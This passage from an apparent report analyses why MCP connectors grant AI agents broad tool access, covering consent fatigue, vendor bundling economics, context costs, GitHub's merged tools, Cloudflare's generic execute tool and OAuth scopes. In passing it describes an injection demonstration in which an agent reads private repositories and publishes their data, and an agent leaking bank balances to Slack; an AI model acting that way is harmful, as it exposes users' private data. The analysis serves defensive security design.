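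The labels were also probably better than a real connector's would be, because their costs perfectly separated the ordinary tools from the stronger ones in every scenario. When the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random values, most of the benefit remained, at least on the two small Qwen models they tested. Labels that gave only the class helped the smaller model but not the larger one, though that test used only 100 scenarios. That result is a reason to doubt that MCP's annotations would help, since they can mark a tool as read-only or destructive but do not grade its power. Parkinson and colleagues found no study of whether agents use those annotations.

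They conclude that labels can complement enforced limits but not replace them. Their results may be out of date for the best models. For instance, they tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 but used the newer Sonnet 5.5 to draft the labels.

### Is it enough to ask before each action?

Unused permissions might be harmless if the host reliably asked the user before every action. An agent with a tool for merging code could not merge anything until the user approved it, so the tool would add nothing to what the agent can do alone. The main drawback of a broad grant for the user would then be a longer list of tools.

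The harm from excess access depends on whether users read what they approve. In their paper on elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. They argue that people tend to approve broad increases in access to get on with their work. *MCP-38* lists as a threat consent fatigue, in which repeated requests wear down a user's attention, but does not measure how common it is.

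The 93% approval rate does not by itself show that users approve requests out of fatigue. If only one request in a hundred was harmful, a user who judged every request perfectly would approve 99%. The 7% that users refused could include all the harmful requests or none of them. Measuring fatigue would require knowing how often users approve requests they should refuse, and whether they do so more often as they see more prompts.

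Fatigue is also a problem for narrow grants. If an agent starts with little access and must ask for each addition, the user sees more prompts and may approve them just as carelessly. A narrow grant reduces the burden only if it already covers most of what the user's tasks need, or if something other than the user, such as a policy the user wrote in advance, can settle routine requests.

Even an attentive user can't refuse an action they are never asked to approve. The attackers who stole Drift's tokens used them directly, so no host could ask for approval. Hosts may also let an agent read without asking, as ChatGPT does under "Allow read actions". The attack in the GitHub demonstration involved reading private repositories and then publishing data from them. Even if reading needed no approval, a prompt before publishing could have stopped the second step if it had shown the user what the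 agent was about to publish.

The same is true of Mac's bank balances. Digital Matters' *What Is Grok Bot?* (2026), published two weeks after the press reported the leak, says that Grok Bot stops for approval before it sends, publishes, pays or deletes anything. If it already did so at the time of the leak, either the Slack post did not trigger the safeguard or somebody approved it. A prompt showing the message and the channel name would have given Mac a good chance to catch the mistake.

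The objection is therefore strongest for actions that are rare and easy to judge, provided that the host always asks for approval and nobody can use the token outside the host. A user who asked for a summary and sees a request to delete a file will probably refuse. A programmer whose agent asks to run forty commands in an hour is less likely to notice a harmful one.

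## Why do vendors ship one large bundle?

A vendor chooses a connector's tools and scopes before it knows what any user will ask for, and several incentives favour a large bundle. Extra tools attract customers while most of the risk falls on users, some users drop out at each later permission request, and copying an existing API takes less work than designing tools for specific tasks. Connectors also compete to be chosen, and some companies sell a broad set of tools as their product. Most of the evidence is indirect. It shows that vendors would profit from large bundles but not that they build them for that reason.

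### The vendor gains and the user takes the risk

Each extra tool lets a connector serve another kind of customer, but if an attacker or a confused agent misuses the tool, the user loses files or money. In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore (2006) argue that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does, and that a system is especially likely to fail when the people guarding it don't suffer from its failure.

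One of Anderson and Moore's examples is card fraud. American banks generally had to refund a disputed payment unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually insist that their cash machines were secure and that the customer was mistaken or lying. Yet the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to staff growing careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously. Banking in the two countries differed in other ways too, so the comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

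Vendors also have trouble getting paid for making their connectors more secure. Anderson and Moore borrow a model from the economist George Akerlof, in which a town has 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they won't pay $2,000 for any car. The owners of good cars then withdraw them, and the price falls towards $1,000. Software buyers can similarly see features but can't judge security. If a vendor spends two months splitting its connector into narrow tools, its product looks less capable than its rival's in the directory.

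The comparison with used cars is too pessimistic in one respect. A consent screen shows scopes, so users can partly see how broad the access is, whereas they could not see a flaw buried in code. But they cannot easily tell which tools behind a scope they will never need.

Hosts also have reasons to tolerate large bundles. Anderson and Moore observe that a company building a platform has to attract the makers of complementary products, and that security requirements make those makers' work harder, so the company tends to neglect security at first. A host that rejected every connector with unneeded tools would have a smaller directory. On its directory page for one connector, *Jentic*, Anthropic tells users that it does not control which tools developers offer and cannot verify that the tools won't change, which leaves the checking to users.

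Vendors bear some of the risk of broad access, because a breach can bring the kind of publicity that followed the theft of Salesloft's tokens. Their incentive to ship it depends on how much of the damage falls on them, and nobody has measured that for connectors.

### Asking once loses fewer users than asking again

A vendor that starts with narrow access must ask for more when a user's task requires it, and the user may give up at each request. If the vendor asks for everything during installation, it faces that risk only once, when the user is already motivated to try the product.

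The best figures on repeated requests come from British open banking, in which people let other companies' apps read their bank accounts. Customers had to re-authenticate with their bank every 90 days. When the Financial Conduct Authority proposed changing the rule in November 2021, it said some providers were losing around 20–40% of their customers at this step, according to UKTN (2022). RegTech Africa traces the range to a single trade association, whose members wanted the rule removed. The regulator also described "high customer drop-out rates" in its policy statement, as quoted by Duncan (2021) in *FCA 90-day rule change ‘huge win’ for Open Banking industry*.

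Some of those customers had presumably stopped using the app and were content to let the connection lapse, so for them the prompt worked as intended. Signing in to a bank again is also more work than clicking "Allow". The regulator accounted for this by dropping the repeated authentication while still requiring providers to obtain the customer's consent at regular intervals.

Connector vendors clearly think about approval prompts. Zapier, which links apps to one another, offers an MCP server that enables actions for every app a user has already connected to Zapier. In its quickstart guide, Zapier advises users to approve the first tool run for the whole session because this "saves you a prompt on every action". If the agent later needs an action that is not enabled, it finds and enables the action itself. Chrome, by contrast, makes users of an extension approve certain new permissions before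 an update can run.

In an invented example, a connector has 40 tools, and a typical user needs 10 of them over a year. The vendor can request access to all 40 in one prompt, or to only the tools the user needs in three prompts as tasks arise. At each prompt, 90% of users accept and the rest abandon the connector. Of 1,000 people who try it, 900 remain after one prompt and 729 after three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). By asking in stages, the vendor therefore loses 171 users, or 19% of those it would have kept with a single prompt.

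Suppose each remaining user is worth $20 a year to the vendor and gets $50 of value from the connector. The expected harm from each unneeded tool is the chance of an accident or attack through it multiplied by the damage. For each dollar users lose this way, the vendor loses five cents in refunds and reputation. The table shows the combined yearly result for everyone, after subtracting the harm from the 30 unneeded tools.

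| Expected harm per unneeded tool | Users, one prompt | Users, three prompts | Vendor, one prompt | Vendor, three prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $39,600 | $36,450 | $17,730 | $14,580 |
| $1.00 | $18,000 | $36,450 | $16,650 | $14,580 |
| $3.00 | −$36,000 | $36,450 | $13,950 | $14,580 |

When the harm is below about 32 cents per tool, the single prompt is better for both the vendor and users as a group, because it keeps 171 people who would have abandoned something useful under staged prompts. Between about 32 cents and $2.53, the single prompt earns the vendor more but leaves users worse off than staged prompts would. Above about $2.53, staged prompts are better for the vendor too.

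The totals don't show that users' interests conflict. The single prompt mainly benefits the 171 people who would have left if shown three. The 729 who would have accepted all three save only two clicks, and each ends up with 30 extra tools.

Making the vendor pay for more of the harm narrows the gap between its threshold and the users', but only up to a point. If the vendor paid 40 cents of each dollar of harm, the two thresholds would match. If it paid the full dollar, it would switch to staged prompts at about 13 cents of harm per tool, when users as a group would still prefer one prompt.

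The acceptance rate matters just as much, and for connectors it is unknown. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. At that rate, 91% of users would remain after three prompts, and the thresholds would drop to about 10 cents and 79 cents. At 80%, the better end of the open-banking range, 51% would remain. Neither rate applies directly to connectors. Someone who refuses a command in Claude Code usually keeps using it, and someone who refuses to let a connector edit files might still use it to search. The example assumes that every refusal loses the user, so it overstates what vendors lose by asking.

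A vendor could settle this by showing half its new users one broad prompt and the other half staged prompts, then comparing how many in each group remained after a few months. Large vendors may well have run such tests, but they have little reason to publish the results.

### Copying an API is cheaper than designing for tasks

Most services already have a REST API, a set of web addresses that other programs use to access the service. Each operation, such as fetching a list of repositories, has a name, a description and defined inputs. An MCP tool needs the same three things, so a developer can turn each operation into a tool without thinking much about what users will want to do.

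*From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 official MCP servers from a catalogue dated July 2025. Of these, 87 relied entirely on the vendor's REST API. In 80 of those 87 (92%), every tool did little more than pass a request to the API and return the answer. Only four servers had tools that coordinated several calls to produce one result, which is closer to how a person would describe a task. Sixty-four of the 87 (74%) offered no setting for choosing a subset of the tools.

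Copying an API takes so little effort that software can do it. Mastouri and colleagues built a generator that turns an API's machine-readable specification into a server with one tool for each operation. In their tests, 76% of the sampled tools worked, and 94.2% did after automated repair of the specifications. Designing for tasks takes more work, because somebody has to identify the tasks, decide which operations belong together and revise the result when users do something unexpected.

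Vendors generally don't expose their whole API. Mastouri and colleagues could compare the tools with the full API specification for 42 servers, partly by using a language model to match them. The median server exposed 19% of the available operations, and only five servers exposed all of them. For APIs with more than 300 operations, the median was 6%. GitHub's server had 51 tools when its API had more than 600 operations.

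The omissions also evidently reflected deliberate, somewhat cautious choices. On average, servers exposed 38% of the operations that read data, 20% of those that delete it, and about 5% of those that manage permissions. This counts against the view that vendors always gain from exposing more operations. It fits vendors worrying about accidents that customers would blame on them, since a deleted project is easier to trace to a connector than a leaked document is.

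The ease of wrapping an API explains how the tools are designed better than it explains how many there are. Nearly 90% of the tools that Mastouri and colleagues matched to an API corresponded to exactly one operation. The resulting tools are general-purpose, and a user who wants one of them usually gets the rest.

Cost is also a poor excuse for keeping the most obvious surplus tools, because removing them can be automated. The researchers' software could drop the kinds of operations that vendors usually omit, such as deleting data or managing users, and merge pairs of similar read operations. Together these steps cut the median number of tools per API by a third, though they did not produce a set of tools for any particular task.

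### Competing for the directory and for the model

For a connector to be used, the user must pick it from the directory, and the model must then pick its tools over similar ones from other connectors. If the model never calls those tools, the vendor gains nothing beyond the installation.

How vendors present a tool can strongly affect whether models choose it. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) gave five models a request and between two and five tools that could all fulfil it, changing one feature at a time and balancing the order of the tools. In a comparison of two email tools, one tool's address field was named `to` and its rival's was named `recipient_id`. Models chose the rival only 1–10% of the time, but 35–51% of the time when its field was named `receiver` instead. The name `recipient_id` may have suggested an account number rather than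 an email address.

Other experiments support this. *ToolTweak* (2025) automated the rewriting of tool names and descriptions, which raised how often models selected a tool from around 20% to as much as 81%. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that models choosing among equivalent tools either fixated on one provider or favoured tools listed earlier.

These results show that vendors have something to compete over, but they concern wording and order, which a vendor can change without adding tools. The closest evidence on breadth comes from another test by Li and colleagues, in which the request asked for an email to be copied to a second person and only one tool had a field for that. All five models picked that tool, even when it was listed second. Models therefore choose a more capable tool when a request needs the extra capability. A vendor cannot know in advance what requests will need, so it has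 a reason to cover as many as possible.

Even here, the extra capability was one more field on an email tool and added no new permission. No experiment has yet compared a connector of five tools with one of 50 to measure how often users install each or how often models call it. Vendors also have reasons to offer fewer tools, since models choose less accurately from longer lists and every tool description takes up space in their context.

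### Selling one connection to everything

An aggregator's product is breadth, since it sells one connection through which an agent can reach many other companies' services. In its listing in Claude's directory, Jentic advertises more than 10,000 APIs and says that every other connector "adds a single integration".

Jentic's connector has only three tools: one searches for an API, one loads the instructions for using it, and one executes the call. PromptArmor's *Jentic Connector Risk* lists the connector as able to read and write. By tool count, it would rank among the narrowest in the directory, but its reach depends on which services the user has supplied credentials for. That reach is therefore far below 10,000 for most people, but it grows with every credential they add. Jentic says agents fetch only the tools they need. This keeps irrelevant descriptions out of the model's context, but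 it doesn't limit what the agent could fetch next.

Zapier, which connects to a similar number of apps, publishes how it charges for tool calls. Each successful call uses two "tasks" from the customer's plan, and failed calls are free. Zapier doesn't limit how many tools a customer can add to a server. An idle tool therefore earns Zapier nothing and costs the customer nothing, but the agent can make a paid call as soon as it finds a use for the tool. If the user must first go to a website to enable the tool, the agent may never make that call.

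The default settings fit that logic. New Zapier servers normally start in an "agentic" mode, in which the agent searches for actions and enables them as requests come up. Someone who connected an accounting app to Zapier two years ago to file receipts could link Claude to Zapier today for help with email and find that the accounting actions are on as well. Zapier also has a "managed" mode, in which the user picks each action and the agent can't enable others. Zapier recommends it to people who need "tightly scoped access". A few clients that run without a conversation start in managed mode, but users of other clients have to switch to it.

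A vendor can offer a broad catalogue of APIs and still let customers limit access tightly. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a free Jentic product that runs on a customer's own computers. It offers the same catalogue of APIs, with fine-grained permissions and a single switch for revoking access. Because an aggregator sits between the agent and every service, it is a convenient place to enforce narrow limits if customers ask for them.

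### What the theory of bundling explains

Economists have a well-developed account of why companies bundle products that buyers might prefer to buy separately. An early analysis, *Commodity Bundling and the Burden of Monopoly* (Adams and Yellen, 1976), compares selling two goods separately, selling them only as a bundle, and offering both options.

In an invented example, a law firm would pay $9 a month for a tool that reads documents and $3 for one that edits them, while a magazine would pay $3 for reading and $9 for editing. If the vendor sells the tools separately, it does best by charging $9 for each, which brings in $18. If it sells them only as a $12 bundle, both customers buy and it earns $24. The bundle earns more because both customers would pay $12 for the pair, even though they value each tool differently, so a single price captures all they are willing to pay.

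*Bundling Information Goods* (Bakos and Brynjolfsson, 1999) extended this to very large bundles. It assumes that an extra copy costs the seller nothing, that a buyer's valuations of different goods are independent, and that buyers can ignore unwanted goods without harm. If the valuations have the same variance σ², the average value per good in a bundle of *n* goods has variance σ²/*n*. As the bundle grows, buyers' average values per good cluster around the mean, so the seller can price the bundle just below its mean valuation and almost everybody will buy it.

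Suppose that buyers' valuations of each good are spread evenly between $0 and $1. The seller of a single good earns the most by charging 50 cents. Half the potential buyers then buy it, so revenue averages 25 cents per potential buyer. With the best price for a bundle of two, that average rises to about 27 cents per good, and with a bundle of 20 it rises to about 38 cents. As the bundle grows further, the average approaches 50 cents per good, nearly everyone gets every good, and the seller keeps nearly all the value.

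This explains much about connectors, because offering an existing tool to one more user costs a vendor almost nothing and users differ in which tools they want. A company that sold each tool separately would have to guess what each user needed, while a bundle contains something for everyone. Bakos and Brynjolfsson later called this advantage "economies of aggregation" in *Bundling and Competition on the Internet* (2000). The advantage does not depend on lower production costs, so the term fairly describes what Jentic and Zapier are selling.

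The cable analogy fails because users can't safely ignore tools they don't need. A cable subscriber who never watches the golf channel loses nothing by having it, but an unneeded tool that can delete files remains available to the agent and to anyone who manages to steer the agent. The user takes on that risk, and vendors don't include it in the stated price.

Suppose that each tool exposes the law firm and the magazine to $4 a month in expected harm. If both customers know this, the law firm values reading at $5 and editing at minus $1, and the magazine the reverse. The bundle is now worth only $4 to each of them, so the vendor earns $8 by bundling and $10 by selling each customer the one tool it wants. A vendor that understood its own interest would unbundle. If the customers don't know about the harm, they go on paying $12 for a bundle that is worth $4 to them, and the vendor has no reason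 to change.

A harm that buyers can see affects the seller like a production cost, because the seller has to lower its price by the same amount. Bakos and Brynjolfsson show that when valuations are spread evenly, bundling stops paying once the cost per good reaches 41% of the highest valuation. When 99% of buyers have no use for any given good, a cost of less than half a percent of the highest valuation is enough. Connectors with dozens of tools are probably nearer to the second case, because most users want only a few. Bakos and Brynjolfsson also note that goods with negative value to some buyers can cancel the benefits of bundling, but their example is advertisements, which people notice.

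Many connectors have no separate price, so vendors can't be using them to extract more money exactly as the bundling models describe. Kobayashi (2005), in *Not Ready for Prime Time*, a survey of bundling research, warned that the vast majority of papers were theoretical, relied on restrictive assumptions, and generally ignored obvious reasons why firms bundle. Convenience is one such reason, and it may matter more here than pricing.

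The theory doesn't imply that sellers should offer only the full bundle, either. *Multiproduct Monopoly, Commodity Bundling, and Correlation of Values*, by McAfee, McMillan and Whinston, gives conditions under which selling a bundle alongside its separate parts is more profitable than selling only the parts. Bakos and Brynjolfsson find that a menu of bundles can earn more when groups of customers want different things. GitHub's tool groups and Zapier's two modes resemble such menus. The question is why the broad option is so often the default.

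### Demand, coarse APIs and youth

Users may want agents that can do everything, and a person who bought an agent to save time has good reason to resent being asked about each tool. Kai, a developer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, lets Claude Code work without manual approval for all his own coding and says, "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time." Anthropic reports that, among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users complete about 25% more pull requests, although keener programmers may have been the first to adopt it.

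But Kai is tired of prompts, which is different from wanting more tools. He also goes back to approving actions himself when Claude reviews code for other teams, so he wants Claude to have broad freedom only for some work. A host could test whether users want broad access by giving a random half of new users a narrow set of tools and a single button that adds the rest. If most people pressed the button and used the added tools, vendors would be supplying what users want. If few pressed it and few quit, demand for broad access would look weak. If few pressed it but many quit, vendors would be right to fear losing users to extra steps.

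Coarse APIs are a better-documented explanation. *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* (Winterford, Vakil and colleagues, 2025) examined plugins that connect Microsoft's Security Copilot to other companies' security products. The study was done for Okta, which sells software for managing identities and access. Three quarters of the plugins supported long-lived API keys, a fifth supported a username and password, and only 5% supported OAuth. The study attributes this largely to the authentication that the security products already offered, which their makers would not rebuild for one AI product.

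They found the same pattern in the remote MCP servers they assessed, where an agent got all the access of the user who authorised it. With Atlassian's server, as it stood in June 2025, an administrator could not let agents edit pages in Confluence, the company's wiki, while barring them from changing tickets in Jira, its task tracker. A vendor that wanted to offer narrower access would first have had to build it. Atlassian owns both the connector and the services behind it, so the coarse permissions were partly its own choice, whereas an independent developer building on Google's scopes cannot change how broad they are.

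Services that already offer narrower permissions help separate this explanation from vendor incentives. If vendors request the narrowest permissions that will work, the API was the obstacle. The evidence so far suggests that they often don't. Databases have long supported read-only accounts, yet most of the database servers that Ma and colleagues studied requested more access than their code used. Zapier can restrict an agent to chosen actions but treats this as the exception. By contrast, the MCP server for Auth0, an Okta product, selects no scopes by default and asks the administrator to choose them, so a vendor can build a narrow default when it wants to. The database result rules out coarse permissions as a full explanation but doesn't show that profit was the motive, since developers who copied the first instructions that worked would produce the same result.

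The products may also be too new for vendors to have refined them. Surapani and colleagues cite surveys that found the protocols connecting agents to tools still immature in security and identity. Developers may first make a connector work, then narrow it once they learn how people use it. Following the same connectors for two or three years would test this explanation. The rapid growth of Dropbox's and Miro's connectors in 2026 is evidence against it, but six weeks early in a product's life don't reliably show how it will develop later.

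If connectors do become narrower, the timing will help show whether experience or incentives better explain the change. Anderson and Moore's account of platforms also predicts that security arrives late, after a company has won its market and wants to lock customers in. Experience would be the better explanation if vendors narrowed their tools gradually and without being told to. Incentives would explain more if vendors did so only after a host changed its rules, a court made them pay for damage or a large customer insisted.

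There is little direct evidence of motive. Mastouri and colleagues inferred developers' choices from code, and Zapier's pricing pages show what it charges for, not why it chose its defaults. The plainest statement of a motive comes from the independent developers of an unofficial server for Atlassian's products, who had no subscriptions to sell. According to Winterford and colleagues, these developers wrote that their server tries a stored password before OAuth because they had put developers' convenience ahead of security.

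## How does the cost of a model's context change the size of tools?

A vendor pays little to add a tool, but the model has to read the tool's description, which uses up part of its limited context. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), a study of MCP designs, explains that tool descriptions, the user's request, the model's reasoning and the tools' results all compete for this space. Developers measure the space in tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word. "Text tokens" is a clearer name, because OAuth's unrelated credentials are also called tokens.

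In November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gave the example of five connectors with 58 tools, whose descriptions took up about 55,000 tokens before the user had typed anything. GitHub's 35 tools accounted for about 26,000 and Slack's 11 for about 21,000, so the number of tools is a poor guide to how many tokens their descriptions use.

The host sends the tool descriptions again each time it calls the model. In *ComplexMCP* (2026), a test of agents with more than 300 tools, the descriptions came to about 30,000 text tokens, and repeated calls brought the total to about 360,000. Providers charge less for repeated text. At the prices in that test, a repeated token cost a tenth as much as a new input token, and a token written by the model cost six times as much as a new input token. If only the first copy of the descriptions were charged as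 new, they would still cost as much as 10,500 tokens written by the model.

Long lists also make models worse at choosing tools. *HumanMCP* (2026) tested whether three small models could find the right tool among 10, 50 or 100. All three lost about ten percentage points of accuracy between the shortest list and the longest. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, fell from 98.4% to 88.2%. Those models are old, but Anthropic's documentation for its current models, *Tool search tool*, still warns that Claude chooses less well with more than 30 to 50 tools. Three average-sized connectors from Claude's directory reach that range.

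Tools take up space in a model's context, which gives vendors a reason to keep their connectors small. That reason is weaker than the total harm would suggest, because all of a user's connectors share one context, and a vendor that adds 20 tools also makes its rivals' tools harder to use.

### GitHub switches most of its tools off

GitHub published its MCP server in April 2025, and in July the documentation still described its tool groups as "all on by default". Outside contributors kept adding tools, and the total peaked at more than 100, according to *Scaling GitHub for your Agents*, a talk by the server's lead developer (Morrow, 2026). Agents became worse at using GitHub and ran out of context sooner. GitHub first let users choose groups of tools and let agents switch groups on as needed, but this made little difference because "everyone used the default settings", as Morrow put it on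 a slide.

In October 2025, GitHub changed which tools its MCP server turns on by default. In *Improving GitHub MCP Server Performance and Resource Consumption*, tonytrg announced that the maintainers had analysed which tools people used and kept five groups on. The features removed from the default included automated workflows, security alerts, notifications and gists (snippets of code that users can publish). Morrow reports that the change cut the initial context by about 49%.

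It also reduced *A*, the set of things an agent can do. Under the new default settings, an agent could no longer start a workflow or publish a gist through the connector. The change narrowed access even for people who never edited their configuration, though the maintainers presented it as a way to save resources and improve tool choice.

However, usage data identifies popular tools, which can still be dangerous. The default groups include `merge_pull_request` and `delete_file`. Users can shorten the list by naming individual tools, but this again depends on them changing a setting. GitHub found that loading only 3 to 10 of the most-used tools took about 60–90% less context than loading the default groups.

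### Merged tools remove choices

GitHub also saved context by merging tools. A merged tool has a `method` field in which the model specifies the operation, so one description replaces several. GitHub first merged the tools for reading pull requests, then those for reviews and issues. In January 2026, it merged the tools for its project boards into three, one each for listing, reading and writing, which saved around 23,000 tokens, or 50%.

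Merging tools makes *A* harder to reduce, because a user can no longer switch off one operation without losing the others in the same tool. It does not increase *A*, since the agent could already perform the same operations.

| Task | Tools before | Tool after | A choice the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a pull request | Four: create a draft review, submit it, delete it, or create and submit at once | `pull_request_review_write` | Letting the agent draft reviews but not publish them |
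| Writing issues | `create_issue` and `update_issue` | `issue_write` | Letting it report new bugs but not close old ones |
| Organising sub-issues | Three: add, remove, reorder | `sub_issue_write` | Letting it add sub-issues but not remove them |
| Reading a pull request | Six, including status, code changes and reviews | `pull_request_read` | Letting it check the status but not read the reviews |

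A host that asks the user before every call can still show which method the model chose. The loss matters most for standing rules, such as "always allow", that apply to a whole tool.

A merged tool can also gain operations without changing the tool list. According to the documentation for version 1.4.0, by June 2026 GitHub's `pull_request_review_write` could also resolve and reopen comment threads, and `pull_request_read` had grown from six operations to nine. If a host stores approvals by tool name, a user's 2025 approval of either tool would also cover its new operations. A count of tools, like PromptArmor's, would not reflect these new operations.

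Merging tools may also have helped some features return to the default set. The October announcement listed pull request reviews and sub-issues among the features being removed from that set, but by June 2026 the default groups contained merged tools for both. Their shorter descriptions would have taken up less of the model's context.

In April 2026, one of the project's own developers, mattdholloway (2026), complained in *OSS granular PRs and issues toolsets* that "you either get all of issue_write or none of it". He or she proposed 20 single-purpose tools, including one that would change only an issue's title and another that would change only its labels. These tools would be narrower than those in the original design, in which `update_issue` handled all such edits.

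At least some of these tools seem to have shipped, since StackScout (2026) lists "granular issue field tooling" in a release eight days later. But the proposal kept them off by default, and the June documentation still lists the merged tools. Few people will benefit if most never change their settings.

### Filtering by token and the read-only switch

GitHub's server can also shorten the list to match the user's token. GitHub's *PAT Scope Filtering* gives the rules for each type.

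| Token | Tools the model sees | What happens if the token lacks a permission |
|---|---|---|
| Classic personal access token | Only those its scopes permit, plus tools that can read public repositories | The server hides the tool |
| OAuth token, on GitHub's hosted server | All enabled tools | The server requests the missing scope, and the host asks the user |
| Fine-grained personal access token | All enabled tools | GitHub's API refuses the call |
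| GitHub App token | All enabled tools | GitHub's API refuses whatever the app's installation does not cover |

If a classic token has only the `repo` and `gist` scopes, for instance, the server hides the tools for notifications and project boards. If the server can't read the scopes, it shows every enabled tool. The extra tools waste context but do not widen access, because the API still enforces the token's limits.

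For the same reason, scope filtering cannot reduce *A*. It hides only tools that would have failed anyway. It does give users another reason to create a narrow token, which saves context as well as reducing risk. But the filter can separate reading from deleting only for public repositories. With a classic token that lacks the `repo` scope, the server keeps the tool for reading files and hides the one for deleting them. Reading a private repository requires `repo`, which also makes the deletion tool appear.

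Read-only mode can separate the two for private repositories as well. It removes write tools, even those the user has requested by name, according to GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide*. An agent in this mode could still read a private repository on an attacker's instructions, but it couldn't publish the contents through GitHub's connector.

Morrow and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog both report that about 17% of users turn the mode on. That is a substantial share for an optional setting, and it suggests that some users want to grant less access when a single switch lets them. The other 83% don't necessarily want their agents to write, since some may not know the mode exists. Users of other connectors may not have such a switch. MCP's read-only annotations could support one, but the blog says no host lets users filter tools by annotation.

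### One tool for a whole API

Merging can continue until a single tool covers everything. Cloudflare, which runs and protects websites, used to offer separate MCP servers for its products, but it could not write tools for all of its API's more than 2,500 endpoints (the addresses where programs send requests). In February 2026 it introduced a server that reaches the whole API through two tools, `search` and `execute`. Together they take up about 1,000 tokens, while one tool per endpoint would take up 1.17 million, according to Carey's *Code Mode*, Cloudflare's own account.

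The 1.17 million figure somewhat overstates the saving. According to the server's documentation, Cloudflare's API would take about 244,000 tokens with the shortest workable tool descriptions. 1,000 tokens is still less than half a percent of that.

For both tools, the model writes a short JavaScript program. Carey gives the example of a user who asks an agent to protect a website from a flood of malicious traffic. The agent first calls `search` with a program that looks through the API's specification for firewall settings. It gets back ten operations, and the specification itself never enters the model's context. The agent then calls `execute` with a program that fetches the site's current rules.

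Some of those ten operations read firewall rules and others change them, but the host receives only a call to `execute` in both cases. If the user chooses "always allow" after a harmless read, the approval also covers every change and deletion that the token permits, across all of Cloudflare's products. If the user chooses to be prompted each time, they have to read JavaScript to know what they are approving. Annotations don't help much because they apply to a whole tool. Marking `execute` as destructive would trigger a warning for every read, while marking it as read-only would be false. Anthropic's directory has a rule against tools that mix read-only and destructive operations.

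### Can checks on arguments or tokens restore control?

A host could fairly easily check the arguments of GitHub's merged tools, because the `method` field takes one of a few fixed values. A rule could allow `create` and refuse `delete_pending`, for example. Rules like this would give users back most of the choices that merging removed. Distinguishing between drafting and publishing a review would need a closer check, because four tools became three methods and `create` now covers both actions.

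The argument to `execute` is a program, which is much harder to check in advance. The program can construct an address while running, using data from an earlier request, so reading the code may not reveal what it will do. Checking each request as the program sends it would be more reliable. Cloudflare gives the program a function for making requests but keeps the credential outside the program. Every request has to go through that function, which could refuse any that deletes something. But the function is part of the vendor's server, so the host and the user depend on the vendor to build the check and tell them about it.

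Anthropic's programmatic tool calling lets an agent write programs without combining its separate tools into one large tool. Claude writes code that calls several tools, but each call reaches the developer's application under the tool's own name. The application could therefore let a program read expense reports but block it from changing a budget.

A narrow token limits `execute` more firmly than any check on the code. When users connect to Cloudflare's server, they choose which permissions to grant, and the server limits the token to those. If a user grants only permission to read firewall rules, `execute` can do only that, whatever program the model writes. The server rejects anything the token doesn't cover and names the missing scope. An agent with this one generic tool and that token would have less access than an agent with GitHub's 41 specific tools and the `repo` scope.

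The token can't replace approval for each action, though, because it can only permit or forbid an operation, while a host can also let the agent ask first. Someone who wants an agent to delete old website records, but only after checking each one, has to allow deletion in the token and rely on a prompt. With `execute`, that prompt shows a program. The user also chooses the permissions before giving the agent a task, so the token may be much broader than the task requires.

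### Loading descriptions only when needed

Tool search saves context without merging tools. In Anthropic's version, the developer still supplies every tool's full description but marks most of them for later loading. Claude's context starts with a search tool and perhaps a few common tools. When Claude needs another tool, it searches by keyword or pattern, and the system adds the descriptions of up to five matching tools by default. Claude then calls the tool by its own name, so a host can still allow `create_issue` and refuse `update_issue`.

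In an Anthropic example with more than 50 tools, tool search cut the text loaded before any work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. In the company's internal tests with large tool libraries, it also raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. The newer model may have gained less because better models handle long tool lists better, though it also had less room to improve.

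Carey objects that somebody has to maintain and test the search function, and that each tool it finds still takes up context. The search may also miss a tool with an unclear name. These drawbacks are minor compared with the loss of control that comes with a generic `execute` tool. Where a host supports tool search, saving context is no longer a strong reason for a vendor to merge its tools.

Tool search also weakens GitHub's reason for switching off most of its tools. A developer can make up to 10,000 tools searchable, and Claude can call any it finds, so *A* includes them all even when the context contains only five. Morrow predicts that agents with thousands of available tools could become normal, and that this may reverse some earlier decisions to offer fewer.

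## What did OAuth's history show about coarse scopes?

An agent can do no more through a service than its token permits, however the host arranges the agent's tools. OAuth defines how an application requests scopes and how the user approves them, but each service defines its own scopes. An application therefore cannot request narrower access than the service offers. According to Li and colleagues, Google Calendar's scope for events was all or nothing until Google added a "free or busy" scope. Before that, an app that needed to know only when someone was busy could also see what they were doing.

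No service could write a separate scope for every need. Li and colleagues examined Google apps including WellyBox, which needs the receipts attached to emails, and TripIt, which needs travel bookings. Google would have to build and maintain a scope for each need, and developers would have to learn them all, so some coarseness is a reasonable compromise. But GitHub, Facebook and Google each decided that their permissions were too coarse, and they responded in different ways.

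### GitHub added narrow permissions and kept the broad one

GitHub's `repo` scope lets an app read and write code in all the user's repositories. It also covers webhooks, which notify other systems of events, and an organisation's team memberships. GitHub has read-only scopes for webhooks and project boards but none for code, though developers were asking for one by 2015. In July 2026, GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* still included the note "Currently, you can't scope source code access to read-only."

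In April 2022, GitHub found that an attacker had stolen OAuth tokens from Heroku and Travis CI, two services that build and run customers' code. GitHub's *Security alert* (2022) describes how the attacker listed the organisations each user belonged to, picked targets and listed their private repositories. The attacker then copied some of the private repositories of dozens of organisations, including npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. GitHub believes the attacker found a key there to npm's systems on Amazon's cloud.

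Limiting each customer's Heroku token to the repositories that the customer ran on Heroku would have left the attacker with less to copy. A read-only scope would not have helped much, because the attacker only read data in every step that GitHub lists.

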